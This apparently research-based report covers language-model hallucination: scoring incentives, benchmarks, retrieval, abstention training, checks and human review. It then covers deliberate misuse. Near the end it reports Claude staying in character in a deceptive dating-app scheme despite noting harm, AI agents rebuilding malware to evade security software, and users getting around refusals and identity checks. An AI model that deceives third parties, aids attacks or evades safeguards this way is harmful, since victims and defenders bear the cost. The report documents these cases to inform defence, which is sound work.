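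The 20% figure applies to a base model and is not a forecast for a finished chatbot. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, and post-training can deliberately break that calibration. A model trained to withhold doubtful dates no longer imitates its training text, and Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. Search can also supply a birthday missing from the training data if a page states it. When nobody has published the date, even a model with perfect search has to abstain.

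### Why guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, yet finished products still often invent answers. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

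They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Condition | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
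| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions alone, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. In the lower half of the table, where both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's earlier lead did not come from greater knowledge. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it did not answer when unsure.

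Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. WildBench gives a little, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains some invented facts.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer that chose methods by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

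### Objections

The theorem about once-seen facts depends on facts being arbitrary, and many are not. A model can often do better than a random guess because a surname may be a clue to a birthplace, or a job title to a degree. The 20% estimate is therefore much more reliable for birthdays than for biographies in general. Kalai and colleagues accept that their setting is simplified, but argue that some of the other simplifications, such as allowing only one way to write each fact, make the estimate too low.

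Models have often invented references to books and articles, just as they have invented court cases, but the invented references are harder to explain by once-seen facts. Publications usually appear in many places, including CVs, library pages and other papers, so few should count as once-seen. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. That is reasonable, but it means developers cannot use the once-seen fraction to work out which subjects are safe. Kalai and colleagues also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

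The argument about scoring has a different weakness. The SimpleQA results show that accuracy rewards guessing, but not that developers' pursuit of accuracy caused today's models to guess. Human raters who prefer confident answers could have had the same effect during post-training. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen how a developer uses benchmark scores, but they also place much of the blame on the industry's shared tests and less on any one company's choices.

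Kalai and colleagues argue that the few existing tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many prominent tests that reward guessing. They would prefer to change the main benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. They concede that real users seldom say how serious a mistake would be, so ordinary benchmarks are more realistic in that respect.

Results from 2026 fit parts of this account. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on its knowledge test, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But on the questions it did not answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer rather than declining 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. That works out to a rise in wrong answers from about 22% to 24% of all questions, roughly equal to the rise in correct answers. Accuracy alone would show the improvement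 but not the increase in wrong answers.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed wrongly far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and was four points more accurate. So a developer can reduce guessing from one model to the next without losing accuracy, even if applying a particular safeguard to a fixed model lowers its accuracy.

### How often current models are wrong

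These results come from the knowledge test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The test is useful here because it scores wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

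The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Fable ran with its fallback on, so another model may have answered some of the questions.

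Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, and gave wrong answers to fewer than one question in twenty. But settings of Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so neither Gemini version scored above 64 or got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. The Gemini versions make fewer errors than Fable largely because they abstain much more. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, which shows that a model does not need to know much to do well on this measure.

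Fable's extra knowledge may be worth the extra errors to someone who can check the answers, but Gemini's tendency to abstain looks safer for a patient asking about Dr Tilbrook.

OpenAI's comparable figures are for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the older, easier set of questions. Its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sol lacked the answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, and Astra did so about half the time.

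To check whether models had learned the published questions, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on those questions and on a private set. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the models had not.

### Why rates from different tests do not match

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Artificial Analysis published a rate of 51%. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

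Reported hallucination rates differ partly because they use different denominators. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, 13% of the questions it clearly tried to answer, and 57% of those it did not get right. All three figures describe the same set of answers, and any of them could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

Hallucination rates also depend on whether single answers or whole responses are counted. Artificial Analysis marks the answer to one factual question, while one of OpenAI's measures counts a whole response as a hallucination if it contains any error. If a response makes 20 separate claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, about 18% of such responses will contain at least one falsehood. A developer could lower that rate by shortening answers, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

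Tests also use different questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 12.1% of the questions wrong on ECLeKTic. This test is in 12 languages and is based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The similarity to Fable 5.2's 12% is a coincidence and does not mean the two models are equally reliable.

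Even one company's figure can be unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then back to 4.2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version and the test run. That variation is nearly as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not give the number of test items, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the change was due to chance.

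Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, which adds another source of error. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. They also warn against using calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, as a substitute for a hallucination rate. A model that answers every question wrongly but always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

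None of these tests measures how often ordinary users encounter a false statement. The questions in AA-Omniscience are meant to separate strong models from weak ones. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on past ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a mistake, and expects error rates to be much higher than in normal use. To estimate the everyday rate, a developer would have to randomly sample ordinary conversations and have people check the facts in each one.

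## Reducing factual error

Developers and users can reduce factual errors at four points. The product can look up documents before the model writes, training can teach the model to abstain when it is unsure, software can check the finished answer, and a person can check it before anyone relies on it. Each method removes errors, though not always the same ones. Bengio and colleagues conclude, however, that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical domains require.

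### Looking up the answer first

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question arrives, so that the model can answer from them. If a patient asks when Dr Tilbrook qualified, the hospital's chatbot finds her biography and then uses it to write the answer.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) published every part of their retrieval system in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They cut a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer into passages of about 400 tokens. A separate model turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. For each question, the software looked for passages that were similar in meaning and for passages that shared words with the question. It merged the results, another model re-ranked the best 20, and the language model received the top five along with the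 question.

The researchers asked five models 50 questions, with and without the guideline passages. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in general ability cannot explain the results. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with reference answers taken from the guideline.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
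|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

With retrieval, hallucinations fell from 42% of answers to 4% across the five models. The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, perhaps because both already scored near the top of the scale, but their hallucinations also fell sharply. Retrieval also shortened answers from an average of 484 words to 264, which left fewer opportunities for error, but the reduction in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

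The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. Three surgeons also rated the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. The automated judge agreed closely with the surgeons, so it may share any bias they had. In an earlier round, human raters found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, compared with the judge's 36%.

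The test also suited retrieval unusually well, because every reference answer came from the guideline that the software searched. A chatbot with retrieval can still hallucinate when its documents lack the answer. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of a chatbot for patients deciding whether to consent to treatment, ChatGPT hallucinated in 15 of 39 answers without retrieval and in 5 of 52 with it. In four of those five cases, the supplied documents did not contain the answer.

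The risk of hallucination also depends on which documents a chatbot searches. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested cancer information chatbots built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models. Without retrieval, about 40% of answers contained a hallucination. On 31 questions covered by the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, a GPT-4 chatbot that searched only that site had no hallucinations, though it declined to answer nine of the questions. One that used Google results had two hallucinations.

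The first chatbot correctly declined to answer any of the 31 other questions, which the site did not cover. The Google version answered 16 of them and hallucinated in six of those answers (38%), close to the overall rate without retrieval.

A search can miss the right passage even when it exists. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, asked a cardiology chatbot the same question about drugs after bypass surgery 100 times in a fresh conversation and 100 times after ten earlier exchanges. The hallucination rate rose from 5% in the fresh conversation to 40% after the earlier exchanges. Those exchanges had influenced the search, which returned passages about a different heart procedure.

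Part of that rise may come from the automated grader, which failed any answer that the fetched passages did not support. A true statement could therefore count as a hallucination if the search had missed the passage behind it. The failed search is still a fault, and Jung and colleagues suggest fixing it by searching on the latest question alone.

A model can also misread the right document. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests models on Canadian case law. Even when the researchers supplied the correct documents, three models reached only 58% to 63% accuracy. The models' errors on the benchmark included misapplying legal tests, attributing statements to the wrong document and confusing a ruling on one case with the general law. Retrieval can even make answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting seizures, cites a study of questions about preventive antibiotics in which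 retrieval lowered the accuracy of two out of three models.

Some vendors have promised more from retrieval than the evidence supports. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said that retrieval in the company's legal research tool cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". They tested three commercial tools and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. The legal research site LLRX warns in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) that the tested versions are now old, but it also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

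The choice of model affects how often a system hallucinates, even when every system can draw on retrieved documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight research systems. The best one combined keyword search with GPT-5, while systems built on the small model Llama3-8B hallucinated in up to nearly half of their answers. Most faulty answers contained an isolated unsupported claim in otherwise sound text.

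*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that offers some evidence about finished work. Each of 127 law students did two legal tasks without AI, two with the retrieval tool Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). That makes about 254 pieces of work per condition. The work done with Vincent contained 3 hallucinations in total, and the work done with o1-preview contained 11 (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). Students had about as many without AI as with Vincent. The numbers are small, and the two tools differ in more than retrieval, so the trial, unlike the cancer study, cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

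### Rewarding "I don't know"

Some questions have no published answer, and the only reliable response to them is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give a rule for deciding when. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L), so t is the threshold for answering.

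Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure that Dr Tilbrook qualified in 2004, and that a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, and the chatbot should guess because guessing earns 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold is 0.5, and guessing still earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 0.75. Guessing then averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the chatbot should abstain.

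No single penalty for errors suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. According to *KARL* (2026), earlier research found that this training tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a related effect, the "hallucination tax", in which a model invents a missing condition to finish an answer.

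Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried using the penalty rule as the reward in training a model with 4 billion parameters, without success. Each training question stated a randomly chosen threshold, and the reward used the matching penalty. The stated threshold had little effect, and the model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

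Their second method worked better. The model gave an answer and a confidence p between 0 and 1, and received the reward

2pv − p²

where v is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. This reward makes honesty the best policy. If the model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, stating 60% confidence earns 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.36 on average. Claiming certainty earns only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and claiming 30% earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27.

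After training, software withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below a set threshold. A hospital could set the threshold at 90% and a quiz app at 30% while using the same model.

Wu and colleagues then measured how much abstaining improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. On a hard mathematics test, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale for the small model, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's confidence was a better guide to its own errors than GPT-5's was, but this does not mean that it knew more mathematics.

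The skill also carried over to factual questions, although the researchers had trained the model only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more questions correctly. But a model that is often wrong, even if it indicates when it is unsure, is useful to users only if the product withholds or flags the doubtful answers.

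Longer answers are harder to handle because they may contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones. Deleting the doubtful claim can make the rest incoherent, so Wu and colleagues had the product highlight it instead. The improvement was much smaller, at 0.183, though Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved only 0.019.

A simpler method is to give the model a fixed reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward sets the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors, so the developer still has to decide how bad an error is.

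A model that abstains should also help the user find the answer. A patient told "I don't know" by the hospital's chatbot, for example, still needs to learn what information is missing or whom to ask. *Abstain-R1* reports that models trained to abstain often follow up with redundant or irrelevant explanations.

### Checking the finished answer

A deployer that cannot retrain a model can still check the model's answers. For example, Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard on SimpleQA in which a model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. Invented details tend to vary between attempts, while well-learned facts tend to stay the same.

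The published scores imply the following results when the questions did not mention scoring:

| Model | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check | Correct, no check | Correct, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

With the check, errors fell by about two-thirds for the first three models and by a third for Claude. Roughly two to four wrong answers were removed for each correct answer lost. The tradeoff was least favourable for Gemini, which lost 10 points of accuracy to remove 19 points of error. Even for Gemini, the check is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

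The scoring method therefore determines whether the check looks like an improvement. It looks worse when only accuracy is measured, but when Kalai and colleagues subtracted a point for each wrong answer, Gemini's responses scored 0.43 without the check and 0.52 with it.

When the question itself stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, Gemini scored 0.46 without the check and 0.55 with it. When the question said there was no penalty, the scores were 0.71 and 0.73, so the version with the check now scored higher on accuracy as well. The other three models showed the same pattern. If the scoring is stated, a system can abstain when errors are penalized and guess when they are not. Before the scoring was stated, the check had kept abstaining under ordinary accuracy scoring, even on questions where a guess might have earned a point.

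The small gain in accuracy at zero penalty came from a change to the last step. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers. The experiment shows that stated penalties let a developer adopt a check without losing accuracy, but the check has to behave differently under different penalties.

Stating a penalty also helped models that had no check. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty. These large models responded to a stated threshold better than the small model that Wu and colleagues trained, but they were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

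Comparing two answers cannot catch an error that the model repeats. If a page in the training data wrongly named Dr Tilbrook as a defendant, both answers might repeat the accusation, and the product would pass it on. Repeated errors may also explain why the check removed so few of Claude's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues describe research on other checks, which measure how much the meaning varies across many sampled answers or look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. Jung and colleagues recommend, but did not test, automatically comparing each answer with the source documents and checking drug doses and the strength of recommendations against a structured database. A database could expose a wrong dose that the model repeats every time, but it could not be used to check claims it does not cover.

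### Human review

People can catch errors that software misses. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Checking also takes time, and clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

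The main weakness of human review is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

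| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was simulated and suggested categories for images, so the result may not apply to a doctor reading a chatbot's paragraph.

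*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

In contrast, another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. This is useful evidence from real consultations, but the comparison covered the notes as a whole and did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so physicians may still miss its rare mistakes even if they use it sensibly most of the time.

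Rare mistakes are probably the hardest for a reviewer to catch. At the 4% rate in the cancer guideline study, a reviewer would read 24 sound answers for every faulty one, and the faulty one might contain only one false claim. Jung and colleagues raise a similar concern about their cardiology chatbot, whose reliable early answers could win a clinician's trust before the search began to fail. Reducing errors therefore does not equally improve reviewers' ability to find those that remain.

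*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI do not consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

A reviewer may be better able to check an answer with a source passage than with an explanation. In the cancer study, a commercial chatbot with retrieval cited the guideline in 89% of its answers, while models without retrieval did so in 6% to 25%. With a citation, the reviewer knows where to look but still has to check whether the source supports the claim. An instruction to "check important information" would leave the patient to search for a court record of the guilty plea invented about Dr Tilbrook, whereas a product that required a link to the record could show that there was none.

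### Why measures against misuse do not help

Training a model to refuse harmful requests, banning abusive users and watermarking output can help against misuse, but none of these measures reduces factual errors in answers to legitimate requests.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests when the answer could lead to harm. A patient who asks who Dr Tilbrook is has made a harmless request, so the model should answer it. The error arises later, while the model is writing its answer. A developer could prevent the invented guilty plea by having the model refuse all questions about named people, but the model would then also withhold her speciality and her hospital. Abstention is more selective because it depends on what the model has learned.

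Banning users does not prevent hallucinations, because the error comes from the model. The patient did nothing wrong, and the model could give the same false answer to the next patient who asks the same question. A ban can stop Dr Tilbrook's former partner from ordering more fake news reports because he is the source of that problem.

A watermark helps software recognise that a model generated a text. The true sentence about Dr Tilbrook's hospital and the false one about her guilty plea come from the same model and would carry the same signal. Someone who detects the signal might decide to check the whole paragraph, but the watermark cannot show which sentence is false.

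## Deliberate misuse and the safeguards against it

When someone misuses a model, the harm may come from the model doing exactly what the user wanted, as it did for Dr Tilbrook's former partner. Comparing the output with the request would reveal no error.

Deliberate misuse also differs from factual error because the person behind it reacts to safeguards. If a chatbot refuses, a fraudster can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts, open another account or try another company's model. A safeguard that blocked 95% of last year's attacks may therefore block a smaller share of this year's.

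The victim is usually a third party, like Dr Tilbrook, who never sees the conversation. Only the user sees it, and they have no reason to report it.

### Tactics up to early 2024

The best-known typology of misuse comes from *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), in which Google researchers analysed 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Their definition of misuse requires a deliberate act, so it excludes hallucination and biased output. It includes attacks on AI systems, which the BSI counts separately from misuse.

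They found ten tactics that exploit what a model can normally do:

| What the user produces | Tactic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Depictions of people | Impersonation | Acting as a real person, for example with a cloned voice |
| | Appropriated likeness | Altering a real person's image or other identifying features |
| | Sockpuppeting | Inventing people and running accounts in their names |
| | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Making sexual images of a real adult |
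| | Child sexual abuse material | Making sexual images of children |
| Depictions of other things | Falsification | Faking evidence, such as documents or news photographs |
| | Infringement of intellectual property | Using someone's work without permission |
| | Counterfeit | Passing off an imitation of a work or brand as the original |
| Distribution | Scaling and amplification | Automating the production and spread of content |
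| | Targeting and personalisation | Tailoring content to particular victims |

Nearly nine in ten cases used these ordinary capabilities and needed little technical skill. The rest were attacks on AI systems, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. Only two were real-world attacks. Impersonation was the most common tactic. The most frequent goals were influencing public opinion (27% of cases), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of colleagues. Harassment made up about 6% of cases. Most of these cases involved intimate images, and all the victims in them were female.

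Because the cases come from news reports, the percentages partly reflect what journalists find interesting, and they leave out fraud that nobody noticed. The cases also predate most use of AI agents. People generally used a model to make text, a picture or a voice, and then ran the scheme themselves.

### Fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks since 2025

Later evidence comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI developers describe misuse found on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a China-based studio that used the model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to chat with their users while posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The apps promised that every profile was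 human, but only about a quarter were. The studio had hired those people to make video calls, which Claude could not do.

The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, such as one in which a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

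Fraudsters use chatbots for familiar schemes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) describes a group in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams in which callers posed as police officers.

Influence operations try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff did real research and apparently did not know who employed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind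 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, and it was the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted. Its impact may have owed little to AI, since people wrote much of the published research. Other operations used AI more but achieved less, so a developer could not tell which of these campaigns mattered by counting AI-written posts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a campaign to promote a fake expert institute that seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write political posts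 in batches of 50, and Anthropic found no sign that they had influenced any real people.

AI has changed cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an espionage campaign had used Claude to carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. In 2026, the company found criminals, lone activists and a Russian espionage group using AI in the same way. The Russian group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised the group's malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt them automatically. This kind of automation takes away much of the time that defenders used to gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools.

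Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Most attackers used Claude for preparation, and at least 67% of the accounts were used to seek help with writing malicious software. Only 6.5% were used to move between computers inside a victim's network, but these accounts had much higher scores on average.

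The rise from 33% to 56% may overstate the change, because Anthropic's detection also improved during the year. The sample also excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught and those it knew too little about to classify. Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but not of how often it happens. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel, not typical. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled scams and intimate images remain limited.

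### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs. Grok is made by xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and part of the same group as X. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January, citing "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

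X first responded with a rule, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In mid-January, it said it had also blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

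Victims and regulators continued to press technology companies to act. In *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Labour MP Jess Asato asked for an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards. The case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. In October, it was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

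Intimate images should be one of the easier kinds of misuse to block. A question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher, but few people have a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a strict filter would block few legitimate requests. The same corporate group controlled the model, the product and the platform, so it could have refused the request, filtered the image or stopped the post. The episode therefore reflects the companies' choice of safeguards more than the limits of what is technically possible.

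### How much a model helps someone who lacks the skills

A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question adds to the risk only if it helps the person asking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

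The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell task alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of significance.

Participants could use mid-2025 models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models; Google's Gemini 2.5; and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on, so the result does not show that safeguards worked.

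The trial doesn't show that the models were useless either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

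Hallucination was one reason the models did not help more. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Current models are much more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is better evidence of the gap between a model's test scores and a beginner's success than of what a beginner could do with a model released in late 2026.

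### Rules, identity checks and refusal training

The simplest safeguard is a usage policy that forbids fraud, weapons development and other harmful activities. Developers can close the accounts of people who violate it, but this deters only people who care about losing their account. Developers also limit who can sign up. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in some countries and can check addresses, payment details and identities.

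Determined users routinely get around such checks. The Russian operators in Latin America used a virtual private network to hide their location. Others bought access from resellers, which open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards. In one criminal case, the attackers used a victim company's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks, so a check on that customer's identity would have found a legitimate business. Identity checks make misuse slower and more expensive, which probably deters a spiteful former partner more than an intelligence service.

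Refusal training changes the model itself. During post-training, developers give it harmful requests alongside harmless ones that look similar, and reward it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest.

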